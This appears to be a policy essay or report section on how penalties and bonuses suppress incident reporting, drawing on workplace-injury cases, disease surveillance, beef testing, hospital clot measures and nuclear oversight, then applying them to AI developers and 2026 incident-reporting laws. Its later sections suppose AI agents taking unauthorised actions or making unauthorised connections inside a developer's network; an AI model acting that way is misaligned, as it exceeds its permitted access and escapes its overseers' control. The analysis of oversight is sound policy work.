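A later survey, reported in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015), asked 1,238 employees in 33 organisations about accidents they had not reported. How supervisors enforced safety rules predicted under-reporting more consistently than the organisation's overall safety climate did. This fits with GAO's review, in which three of the four studies of safety culture and reporting found that a good safety culture made reporting more likely.

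OSHA's audits suggest that inaccurate injury logs are common. Almost half of the 264 worksites it audited had errors that would have changed the rate it used to choose sites for inspection. But OSHA had not picked a representative sample, and many of the errors were slips, such as a wrong number of days away from work. Together, the studies and audits are good evidence that injury logs are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that prizes are the cause.

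### Broken bones and first-aid logs

In 2002 a joint venture called KFM began building the Skyway, a $1.7 billion section of the new eastern span of the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge. It reported 1.47 injuries per 100 workers in 2004, when the average on other large bridge projects in the area was 8.67. After newspapers questioned these figures, state legislators asked for an audit.

The California State Auditor's *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2006) describes incentives at several levels. One plan for welding crews offered each worker $200 to $600, depending on speed and productivity, for finishing one of the 28 steel boxes in the bridge's foundations, but nobody got a bonus if there had been a recordable accident. The foreman received twice as much as the workers. Injuries were also a factor in the bonuses of superintendents, the managers above him.

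KFM had logged 23 injuries by September 2005. The auditors found signs of 15 more injuries and an illness that might have belonged in the log. In one case, a doctor told a welder who had hurt his elbow not to climb or use his right arm for 21 days. The welder said he spent about a week on light duty, looking after heat blankets and doing odd jobs. KFM replied that the injury was not recordable because he could still perform his routine job functions. The auditors had no power to decide such disputes and passed the cases to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator.

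Cal/OSHA concluded in June 2006 that KFM had failed to record, or had wrongly recorded, as many as 13 injuries. According to EHS Today's *Bay Bridge Contractor Failed to Report Injuries, Cal/OSHA Concludes* (2006), one of these workers had been knocked unconscious and another had fallen from a truck and become disabled. KFM had entered both cases in its first-aid log but had not counted them. The penalties came to $5,790. Ten welders on the top rate would have earned more than that for a single foundation box. A spokesman said the company would appeal and described the matter as one of record-keeping and paperwork.

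The auditors wanted Cal/OSHA to check employers' logs systematically, but the agency took no action on this, according to the follow-up in the California State Auditor's *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2007). The agency pointed out that the KFM investigation had taken more than 400 hours of an inspector's time, which works out to less than $15 in penalties per hour. Its acting chief had told the auditors that finding serious hazards mattered more than policing forms.

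Bonuses were probably not the main reason workers kept quiet. The auditors surveyed 565 current and former KFM workers and received 139 replies. Twenty-four people who had been hurt said they felt pressure not to report their injuries. Fourteen workers feared losing their jobs or some lesser retaliation, while five mentioned incentives, which the survey had not asked about. The auditors didn't verify these answers, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

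The link with money was much clearer at three nuclear plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government power company. TVA had hired Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, to do maintenance under a contract that included bonuses for keeping injuries below set levels. The bonuses depended on the numbers of recordable and lost-time injuries, as defined by OSHA, according to Alarcón (2014) in the appeal court case *United States v. Cardin*. Walter Cardin, the contractor's medical case manager, treated injured employees, wrote up their injuries and recommended how to classify them.

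At Cardin's trial in 2012, prosecutors presented evidence on more than 80 injuries that he had not properly recorded between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones, hernias and torn ligaments. Some employees testified that they were denied medical treatment or had to wait for it. The Shaw Group had used the false injury rates to collect over $2.5 million in bonuses. Cardin was sentenced to 78 months in prison, and the company repaid twice that amount, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013).

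Cardin denied misclassifying injuries on purpose and denied knowing that bonuses depended on his classifications. Investigators found emails he had sent on the subject. He also testified that he was only the first of three people who assessed each injury, and that his superiors were responsible for the errors. The jury convicted him, and the appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence. The verdict didn't establish how much his superiors knew, and the company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

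The case shows how much work it can take to prove that someone has misclassified incidents. Investigators spent six years on it, obtained over 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. They could do so because the injured employees and their medical records were still available.

### Under-reporting without a cash prize

Bonuses played a smaller part at Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure. British law required it to report two main kinds of injury: major injuries, such as broken bones and amputations, and lost-time injuries, which kept someone from working for more than three days in a row. Lost-time injuries are less serious and, in most industries, more common. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that Network Rail and its contractors were reporting about one lost-time injury for every major one, when it would have expected at least two.

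The *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), by the rail industry's safety standards body, RSSB, estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years in the two Network Rail divisions responsible for maintenance and construction projects. The review assumed that work of this kind produces 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for every major injury, partly because the reported ratio had risen to 2.7 after the problem came to light. On that assumption, 37 to 42 per cent of the divisions' lost-time injuries were missing, which implies that they had reported about 1.7 for every major injury.

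The method works because a broken leg is harder to hide than a strained back. Its accuracy depends on the assumed ratio, and it will miss some underreporting if major injuries go unreported too. Network Rail's own analysis found that some major injuries had gone unreported, mostly because staff had misunderstood the less obvious categories.

The reviewers concluded that most of the missing reports had been deliberately withheld. Staff chose not to report injuries they knew they should report, managers used incentives to discourage reports, and some contractors had unwritten policies against reporting. The reviewers blamed pressure and fear, which they traced to safety targets, league tables, contract terms linked to injury counts, repeated reorganisations and a strict attendance policy. Cost-cutting had also led contractors to rely more on temporary workers without guaranteed hours, who could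 lose shifts without being dismissed.

Before RSSB's review, the trade union Unite had publicly attacked Network Rail for paying seven directors bonuses that partly reflected the company's safety performance, according to SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011). RSSB found only an indirect link between injury figures and bonuses, and did not think it had been a significant cause of under-reporting. It found no evidence that directors or senior managers had ordered anyone to suppress reports. The directors had believed that accidents were falling because of better equipment and working practices.

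RSSB based its account of the causes on 81 interviews and on calls and messages to a confidential reporting line, and acknowledged that these were not a statistical sample. Of the 36 people who gave information through the line, 31 thought injuries were going unreported, which is unsurprising since RSSB had asked for such cases. Some line managers deliberately withheld the leaflet that told staff about the line, which was some of the behaviour the review was investigating.

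This case matters for AI safeguards triggered by incident reports because it shows that reports can be suppressed even when nobody at the top wants false figures. Directors can set a target in good faith, praise those who meet it and see the reported accident rate fall, which seems to confirm their policy. They can't tell whether there are fewer accidents or only fewer reports until someone compares the figures with something harder to hide.

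### Low injury rates at Texas City

Even an accurate injury count can mislead if it measures the wrong danger. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness.

The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its report in 2007. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid. A gauge showed the wrong level, and an alarm failed to sound. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited near temporary trailers where contractors were working. The Board found that maintenance and training had been deteriorating for years, and that managers had misjudged the refinery's safety because its rate of personal injuries was low.

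An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reached a similar conclusion that year about all of BP's American refineries. BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that it was managing process safety well. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, whereas most recorded injuries come from falls, cuts and strains. A refinery can therefore lower its injury rate without testing its alarms. According to GAO, the panel also found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

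The low injury rate at Texas City may have been roughly accurate, so the case is weak evidence that bonuses made workers hide injuries. It is better evidence that rewarding one kind of safety can draw attention away from another. An AI company that counted only incidents that had harmed its users could make the same mistake by taking a low count as proof that its controls on a powerful model were working.

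Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote a book about the disaster, argued that companies had to measure process safety separately and make their managers care about the results. He also warned that once an indicator has consequences for people, they have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the danger it is supposed to measure. This applies to leading indicators as well as to injury rates. If a manager's bonus depends on having few overdue alarm tests, the manager can have the tests done properly. But the manager can also improve the number without making the plant safer, by extending the deadlines or telling technicians to rush through the tests and tick the boxes.

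In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade association, responded to the disaster by publishing Recommended Practice 754, which the Chemical Safety Board had asked for. It sets out new indicators in four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover escapes of material from tanks, pipes and other equipment, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts challenges to the safety systems, such as pressure rising beyond a safe limit. Tier 4 measures the state of the protections, including whether inspections are up to date. Companies report the first two tiers publicly and use the other two mainly within each plant.

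The standard partly addresses Hopkins's concern by setting numerical thresholds. A release can qualify for Tier 1 because more than a set quantity escaped within an hour, even if nobody was hurt, so a manager can't keep it out of the count by giving an injured worker light duty. But the company still has to notice the release and estimate its size, and a manager whose bonus depends on the count may prefer a lower estimate.

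### Rules against punishing people who report

American regulators have moved back and forth on rate-based incentives. In 2000 OSHA issued a standard on strain injuries that required employers to make sure their policies didn't discourage workers from reporting such injuries, but Congress overturned it the following year. In 2011 the agency barred members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from using rate-based incentives. One regional office estimated that almost 20 per cent of its participants were breaking the new policy.

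In a March 2012 memorandum, OSHA warned other employers about prize draws limited to uninjured workers and team bonuses that one injury could cancel, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). Such a program might break the law if losing the reward would dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. OSHA preferred that employers reward people for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses. According to GAO, OSHA extended its ban on rate-based programs to a scheme for small employers in 2013 and added a description of incentive policies to its inspectors' manual in 2015.

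The main legal change came in 2016, when OSHA amended its record-keeping rule. The amended rule required employers to have reasonable procedures for reporting injuries and prohibited them from dismissing or otherwise punishing anyone for using them. The law already prohibited retaliation, but a worker had to file a complaint within 30 days. The new rule allowed OSHA to cite an employer even if no worker had complained. In explaining the rule, the agency suggested that withholding a bonus because someone had reported an injury would probably violate it.

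OSHA softened this position in an October 2018 memorandum, which said that the rule did not prohibit incentive programs, including rate-based ones. An employer could withhold a prize after a reported injury if it had taken adequate steps to make employees feel free to report. If the prize was substantial, just telling employees they could report might not be enough. The employer could also reward them for spotting hazards, train them in their right to report, or check their willingness to report. As of 2025, OSHA had withdrawn neither the rule nor the memorandum, so a rate-based bonus remained lawful for most employers if they took such precautions.

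The rule protects workers who report injuries to their employer. It does less to stop a manager from classifying a reported torn ligament as a first-aid case. OSHA has to address that through its ordinary record-keeping requirements, and to prove a violation, inspectors have to interview workers and compare their medical records with the injury log.

### The case for incentive programs

Supporters of incentive programs argue that prizes remind people to work safely and show that managers care about the results. Several studies have found lower injury rates at companies that use them. A review commissioned by OSHA in 1998 argued that these studies could not distinguish fewer injuries from fewer reports, but some of the improvement may still have been real. Money changes how people work in other respects, so it probably makes at least some of them more careful.

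The Bay Bridge offers some support for this view, because it suggests that a contractor can run a fairly safe site and still keep a false log. The injuries that Cal/OSHA added to the record for 2004 doubled KFM's rate, but only to about 3 per 100 workers, around a third of the average on other local bridge projects. There may have been more that nobody found. Still, the auditors thought that KFM's safety program followed good practice in many ways, with job-by-job hazard analyses and daily reminders. In their survey, 47 of the workers who answered praised the program. Cal/OSHA's acting chief pointed out that nobody had died on the project and that very few workers had been seriously injured.

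The effect of an incentive also depends on the workplace. GAO concluded that a program that discourages reporting in one workplace may have no effect in another where people trust their managers. RSSB blamed the combination of targets and Network Rail's culture, and thought that numerical targets could work in a company that treated a missed target as a chance to learn. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because the regulator would have to judge a company's culture from outside before deciding whether to believe its numbers.

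Behaviour-based rewards are easier to defend than injury bonuses, because workers can earn them even if they report injuries. Workers may submit trivial safety suggestions to collect a gift card, but that nuisance is less serious than a missing injury report, which can leave a dangerous machine running.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These cases make it plausible that AI companies would misclassify or withhold incidents they know about. Construction workers and managers did so for bonuses of a few hundred dollars or out of fear for their jobs, and a pause in training could cost a developer many millions. The Network Rail case suggests that a developer's staff might do the same without being told to, if they believed that reports would get them or their team into trouble.

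The injury cases are a poor guide to whether a developer would look for incidents. A worker who breaks an arm knows about it at once, whatever the employer spends on monitoring, so the bonus only affects whether the worker reports it. A developer that doesn't monitor its AI agents may never learn of an incident, and so may never have to decide whether to report it.

Injured people also have reasons to speak up that an AI system's operator may lack. They need treatment and may want compensation for lost wages, and seeking either creates records that the employer doesn't fully control. Twelve of the 15 possible injuries that the California auditors identified were missing from KFM's log but were in the state's own database of compensation claims. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti relied on insurance claims, and the prosecutors in the Cardin case relied on medical files. An unauthorised action inside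 a developer's own network may leave no second record. The undercount could then be larger than in construction, and it would be much harder to estimate.

The illness the auditors found on the Bay Bridge is a closer parallel than the injuries. Welders on the Skyway had breathed manganese fumes above the legal limit between May 2003 and March 2004, according to a Cal/OSHA inspection. The workers' lawyers referred some of them to a psychologist, who later diagnosed neuropsychological injuries and attributed these largely to welding fumes and dust. KFM disputed both the alleged violations and the link between the illness and the work. The welders could not tell how much manganese was in the air without samples, and several complained that KFM would not show them the results.

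## Regimes in which finding a problem brings restrictions

A new virus, bacteria in raw meat or a blood clot without symptoms can stay hidden until somebody pays to look for it, unlike a broken arm. Finding one of these hidden problems can also bring restrictions or penalties from outside. Governments, meat companies, hospitals and nuclear plants that search for such problems are therefore closer to an AI developer whose findings can trigger safeguards than a construction crew with a safety bonus is.

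### Travel bans after a disease report

In November 2021 a private laboratory in South Africa noticed that a standard COVID-19 test kept failing to detect one of the virus's genes. Researchers sequenced some of the samples and found a variant with an unusually large number of mutations. The government reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November and announced it the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The European Union, the United States and others soon imposed restrictions too, although the WHO had advised against hasty bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants.

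The variant, which the WHO named Omicron, had already spread beyond the region. Dutch health officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, by which time Omicron was spreading widely there.

South Africa continued to look for variants anyway, and early in 2022 its scientists identified and announced two more, BA.4 and BA.5. One reason may be that silence would have gained the country little. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had posted Omicron sequences in a shared international database, and a British virologist had drawn attention to them on 23 November. Outside discovery was therefore almost certain, and a country loses least by reporting when others would find the problem anyway. The episode may still have discouraged other countries from looking for variants, but this would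 be hard to detect, since a government that decides against building a sequencing laboratory has no reason to announce why.

China was slower to report SARS, another respiratory disease. Health authorities in Guangdong told the national ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). The following February an infected doctor spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and passed the disease to at least 16 people. By May about 7,000 people in 30 countries had caught it. In *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) criticised China for failing to report promptly and let WHO experts help. They noted that plans to contain a severe flu pandemic depended on recognising human-to-human spread within about three weeks of the first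 case, so even a short delay in reporting could do great damage.

In *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the economists Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) model a government's choice whether to report an outbreak as a signalling game, in which one side has private information and the other reacts to what it reveals. The government has evidence of an outbreak, but the evidence may be wrong. Reporting may bring medical help, but it is also likely to make other countries cut trade. Keeping quiet may avoid these sanctions, but it raises the risk of a large epidemic.

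Their first result is that some sanctions encourage reporting. Trading partners may restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, because they fear it has missed an outbreak. The country then has less to lose by reporting one.

The second result is that better detection technology may not produce more reports. In an invented example, full sanctions would cost a country $100 million, and its partners scale their sanctions to how likely they think an outbreak is. With a crude test, the partners put the chance at 60 per cent after a report and 20 per cent after silence, so reporting costs the country an extra $40 million. With an accurate test, they might put it at 95 per cent after a report and 5 per cent after silence, provided they assume that a silent country has found nothing. Reporting would then cost an extra $90 million. If a nearby epidemic led the partners to put the chance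 after silence at 50 per cent, the extra cost would fall to $45 million.

Malani and Laxminarayan's third result is that informal surveillance, such as news stories and messages between doctors, is an important way for outbreaks to become public and is less likely to discourage governments from disclosing what they know. A government can't stop it by closing a laboratory.

Sanctions can also affect how hard a country looks for outbreaks. In its summary of the work, One Health Trust (2011), a research institute, noted that countries faced no penalty for failing to report, and that aid given only to countries that report could give them a further reason to cut back their own surveillance. The effect of aid is surprising, since aid should make a finding more welcome. Perhaps a country that can count on help once an outbreak is obvious loses less by catching it late.

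Meningitis in Africa offers a test of these ideas. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) collects the reports that 54 African countries made to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. Two changes during that period affected the consequences of reporting. In 1988, after an outbreak connected with the Hajj, Saudi Arabia tightened its vaccination requirements for pilgrims, so a country that reported meningitis risked making the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. In 1996, a new international scheme began supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks.

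Reporting fell after the first change, especially in countries that had reported relatively few cases between 1966 and 1979. After the second change, reporting rose among countries that had not previously reported outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues concluded that such incentives probably matter more in the long run than help with surveillance.

Other explanations are possible. Vaccinating pilgrims may have prevented some outbreaks, and 1996 was a year of severe epidemics that countries might have reported anyway. But the fall was concentrated in countries that weren't already known for frequent large epidemics, which could most plausibly leave outbreaks unreported. This fits a change in reporting better than a change in disease. The figures can't show whether governments looked less for outbreaks or reported fewer of the ones they found.

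### Beef grinders that agreed not to test

The US Department of Agriculture has banned the sale of ground beef contaminated with E. coli O157:H7 since 1994. This strain of bacteria can destroy the kidneys, and it had killed four children in an outbreak at the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. Hamburger makers, known as grinders, often buy trimmings from several slaughterhouses and mix them. A grinder can tell which supplier the bacteria came from if it tests each delivery before mixing, but usually not if it tests only the finished meat.

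*Trail of E. Coli Shows Flaws in Ground Beef Inspection System* (Moss, 2009), a New York Times investigation, reported that many large slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders that agreed not to test their deliveries. The slaughterhouses feared that if one grinder found E. coli, meat they had sold to others would be recalled. Timothy Biela, the food safety officer at American Foodservice, said his company had stopped testing trimmings a decade earlier because suppliers refused to sell to it. If the company found E. coli, it would have to tell the government, which would trace the meat back to the slaughterhouse. Even a customer as large as American Foodservice, which ground 365 million pounds of hamburger a year, could not insist on testing.

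The retailer Costco did test its trimmings and said the meat company Tyson would not supply it for that reason. Tyson declined to respond to the accusation but said it did not and could not prohibit grinders from testing.

The agreements were unwritten and Moss's account of them came from officials at two grinding companies, so nobody knows how common they were. A government survey of more than 2,000 plants found that half of the grinders did not test their finished beef, and only 6 per cent tested incoming ingredients at least four times a year. But testing also costs money, which industry officials argued could unfairly burden small processors, and many grinders relied on the slaughterhouses' own tests. The survey doesn't show how much of the lack of testing was due to these reasons and how much to fear of losing a supplier.

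Cargill, one of the largest grinders, relied on its suppliers' tests and checked only the finished product. In May 2007 it found E. coli in some hamburger but could not work out which supplier was responsible. That October it recalled about 845,000 pounds of patties after an outbreak that made an estimated 940 people ill. One of them, a 22-year-old dance instructor named Stephanie Smith, was in a coma for nine weeks and lost the ability to walk.

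State officials in Minnesota traced the outbreak to Cargill. They compared bacteria from patients with bacteria in leftover patties from Smith's aunt's freezer, and found that several victims had eaten hamburgers made on the same day. Because of the missing tests, neither Cargill nor the federal government could then trace the contamination to a particular slaughterhouse. Missing logs would hamper the investigation of an AI incident in much the same way.

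Some slaughterhouses may also have avoided looking for E. coli. A lobbyist for the largest meat processors told officials that plants with aggressive testing programs typically found it in as much as 1 to 2 per cent of their trimmings, while some plants implicated in outbreaks had found none. He had an interest in defending the companies that tested most, but his point is sound, because if 1 per cent of samples are contaminated, a plant that tests ten has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing.

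In 2007 the Department of Agriculture recommended that processors run a few tests a year to check their suppliers' results. When the industry resisted, the department let the suppliers run these checks themselves. An official said that the department could order testing but had to consider the effect on companies as well as on public health. After Moss's article, the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, called Smith's story unacceptable and said the government should do more, according to Beef Today's *News Story Puts Spotlight on Food Safety*.

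The department has since tightened its rules without requiring all grinders to test the meat they buy. In 2012 it extended the ban to six more groups of E. coli. Since 2013 companies have had to hold any batch that government inspectors sample until the result comes back. In 2014 the department began tracing meat to its suppliers as soon as an initial test at a grinder was positive. A rule adopted in 2015 requires grinders, including shops, to record where the meat in each batch came from.

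A positive result costs a company much less if it has held the batch, because it can destroy or cook the meat still in its warehouse instead of recalling it publicly. Better records make it harder for one supplier among several to escape notice. Faster tracing might give slaughterhouses even more reason to discourage their customers from testing voluntarily, but slaughterhouses can't discourage a government inspector from taking a sample.

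### Hospitals that find more blood clots

A patient recovering from surgery may develop a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. The clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Doctors call both conditions venous thromboembolism (VTE). Because some clots cause no symptoms, a hospital that scans more patients will generally find more clots.

The US government counts these clots in a measure called PSI 12, which is part of a broader safety score, PSI-90. That score affects hospitals' payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The quarter of hospitals with the worst results on a set of hospital-acquired conditions lose 1 per cent of their Medicare payments, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

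Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost, two doctors at Johns Hopkins, called the resulting problem surveillance bias in the medical journal JAMA in 2011. Hospitals that look harder for a complication record more of it, so they can appear to give worse care. Haut and Pronovost argued that hospitals could be compared fairly only if they followed the same rules about whom to test.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, looked for this bias in Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. Per 1,000 patients, the group that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the group that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. The clot rates were adjusted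 for differences in patients' risk.

Hospitals with more clots might scan more because more of their patients have swollen legs or trouble breathing. The study was observational, so it can't rule this out. But its figures imply roughly 16 clots per 100 scans in the group of hospitals that scanned least and 8 per 100 in the group that scanned most. This comparison is rough because the clot rates are adjusted and one patient may have several scans. Still, the lower yield suggests that the hospitals that scanned most were testing patients with weaker signs of a clot, as one would expect if they were looking harder.

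Hospitals that seemed better in other ways also recorded higher clot rates. Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on features such as size and number of accreditations. The top quarter gave the recommended treatment to prevent clots 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent in the bottom quarter, yet recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8. A patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate could easily have picked the wrong one.

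Others questioned whether such studies had adjusted properly for patients' risk. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates*, therefore repeated the comparison with more detailed clinical records. The hospitals that scanned least found clots in 1.13 per cent of patients and those that scanned most found them in 1.92 per cent, a ratio of 1.7, compared with 2.7 in the Medicare claims. The bias was smaller but still large enough to matter, and Ju and colleagues advised against using the measure in public reports or to set payments. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, explored how clots without symptoms, found only because of extra scans, could place hospitals in the wrong performance category.

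These studies are strong evidence that looking harder makes a hospital's record worse, but they don't show that hospitals scan less to protect their scores. A doctor who suspects a fatal clot has reasons to order a scan regardless of the hospital's ranking, including concern for the patient and fear of a lawsuit. Scanning less may sometimes be the right choice, because drugs that treat clots can cause serious bleeding. Edwin Livingston, a deputy editor of JAMA, warned in an editorial published with the 2013 study that excessive vigilance might harm care, according to the medical news site MDedge.

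The government kept the measure but narrowed it. An earlier version of *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate*, the technical definition from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, included clots in the lower leg. By August 2025 the definition included only clots higher in the leg and those that had reached the lungs. These clots are generally more dangerous and more likely to cause symptoms, so the number found should depend less on how many patients a hospital scans.

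The argument resumed in 2026, when CMS proposed a new measure of clots after surgery that would use electronic medical records. The American Hospital Association (2026) objected that the measure overlapped with an existing one and might lead doctors to prescribe too many blood thinners. It also noted that 65 per cent of the work group that reviewed the measure did not support it. The association represents the hospitals that would be judged, but it did not oppose all measurement of harm. It wanted similar measures based on medical records to replace PSI-90, which it considers unreliable.

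CMS adopted the new measure in July, starting with payments for the 2030 fiscal year, and dropped two measures of whether patients received treatment to prevent clots. Medical records are more informative than insurance claims, but a clot still has to be found before a doctor can record it. A hospital could score well on the old measures by giving the treatment, however many scans it ordered, so in this respect CMS has moved towards a type of measure more open to surveillance bias. The immediate financial risk is small, because the program that will use the new measure cuts payments to hospitals that fail to submit data, whatever their clot rates. But CMS will eventually publish the results, so a high clot rate could still harm a hospital's reputation.

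### Counting shutdowns at nuclear plants

In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced the Reactor Oversight Process to determine how closely it inspects each nuclear plant. Plants report performance indicators every quarter, and NRC inspectors make their own findings. The NRC grades each indicator and finding green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst. A plant with only green grades receives just the basic inspections, while worse grades bring more inspection and eventually an order to shut down.

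One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a running reactor. Some are automatic, and in others a control room operator decides to stop the reactor. More than three scrams in 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly ten months, turn the indicator white and lead to an extra inspection. More than six turn it yellow, and more than 25 turn it red.

When the NRC was developing the system, people in the industry worried about including manual scrams. If a manual scram counts against the plant, an operator who sees an ambiguous reading has a reason to wait and see whether it returns to normal instead of shutting down the reactor at once. This concern was a prediction and did not rest on cases of delayed shutdowns. But the NRC took it seriously because hesitation in a control room could be so dangerous.

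It tested substitute indicators with different wording, then kept the original, which still counts both automatic and manual scrams. Leaving out manual scrams would have created another way to improve the figures, since an operator who expected an automatic shutdown could have shut the reactor down manually first to keep the event out of the count.

The incentive to hesitate is probably weak for other reasons. American reactors average less than one unplanned scram a year, so a typical plant can have one without coming near the threshold. Crossing it brings an inspection, which takes staff time but doesn't keep the reactor shut down. The shutdown itself can cost a large plant roughly a million dollars a day in lost electricity sales, which is a much stronger reason to hesitate than a white indicator. A plant also couldn't easily conceal a scram, because it must notify the NRC within hours,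 resident inspectors work at the site, and the grid operator sees the power disappear.

The NRC's indicators are less useful for faults that nobody has looked for. In 2001 the agency asked certain plants to check by the end of the year for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. The check required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, persuaded the NRC to let it run the reactor until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The plant, whose performance indicators had been green, stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC to justify the delay.

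### When the person who looks isn't the one who pays

In all these cases, the people in a position to find a problem are different from those who bear most of the cost. South African scientists found Omicron, and airlines and hotels lost customers. Doctors order scans, while hospital managers deal with the penalty. The beef trade shows how those who would bear the cost can put pressure on those who might look for a problem. Slaughterhouses could refuse to sell to a grinder that ran tests, so they didn't have to falsify any results.

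AI developers could be in a similar position to the slaughterhouses. A business that builds products on a developer's model, or an outside evaluator testing it, may notice the model acting without authorisation. If that could force the developer to restrict the model, the developer would have a reason to prefer customers and evaluators who don't look too closely. It might not need to state this preference in a contract, since both depend on the developer for access.

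A rule that makes testing compulsory takes away much of this power. The Department of Agriculture officials who buy beef for school lunches test all of it. One supplier, Beef Products, treated fatty trimmings with ammonia to kill bacteria. In 2007 the department's main meat safety division was so confident in the process that it exempted the company from routine testing of meat for the general public. The school lunch officials kept testing, and between 2005 and 2009 they found E. coli in the company's meat three times and salmonella 48 times, as Moss reported in a second article that year. Salmonella turned up in 36 of every 1,000 tests, compared with nine for the program's other suppliers.

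Beef Products responded that its testing regime was more likely to detect contamination, the same defence a hospital with a high clot rate might offer. This would be a good defence if the company had chosen to test more thoroughly than its rivals. When a single buyer applies the same test to every supplier, differences in how thoroughly companies test can explain much less of the difference in detected contamination.

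The school lunch tests kept contaminated batches out of school kitchens. Officials in the main division said they had not known about the results, although the two divisions worked in the same building. They withdrew the exemption only after the newspaper showed them the figures.

Compulsory tests can also be unreliable. In one industry trial, some laboratories used by food companies missed E. coli in as many as 80 per cent of deliberately contaminated samples. A company that has to test but would rather find nothing could choose one of those laboratories. The government can prevent this by taking its own samples, but only if it takes enough. In 2009 the Department of Agriculture was carrying out about 15,000 spot checks a year across thousands of meat plants and shops, and acknowledged that these were not meant to be comprehensive.

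## AI incidents in 2026: what had to be reported, who found them and what followed

In 2026, American law required AI developers to report certain incidents once they knew about them, but largely left them to decide how hard to look. No American law gave anyone the job of testing for incidents inside an AI company, whereas school lunch officials found contaminated beef because testing it was their job.

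### Deadlines that start at discovery

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest models reach. These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California can fine developers with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum fine for a violation would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. That gives the company little reason to report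 an incident if a pause might follow.

The reporting deadline doesn't require a developer to look for incidents, but two other provisions come closer. A large developer has to publish a framework that covers how it identifies incidents. Every three months it also has to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides how much monitoring to promise.

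New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened. This deadline is shorter but starts at much the same point, and it could encourage a company to delay that determination.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. Keeping track arguably includes a duty to look for incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, suggests that they identify incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by telling customers and users how to report problems. These methods suit harm that outsiders have already noticed, but would be much less useful for finding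 an unauthorised connection that an agent made during an internal test. The code gives developers between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, starting when they learn that their model was involved.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour exposes private data, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under the rules of a particular industry. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. In October 2026, Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares, so this rule didn't yet apply to it.

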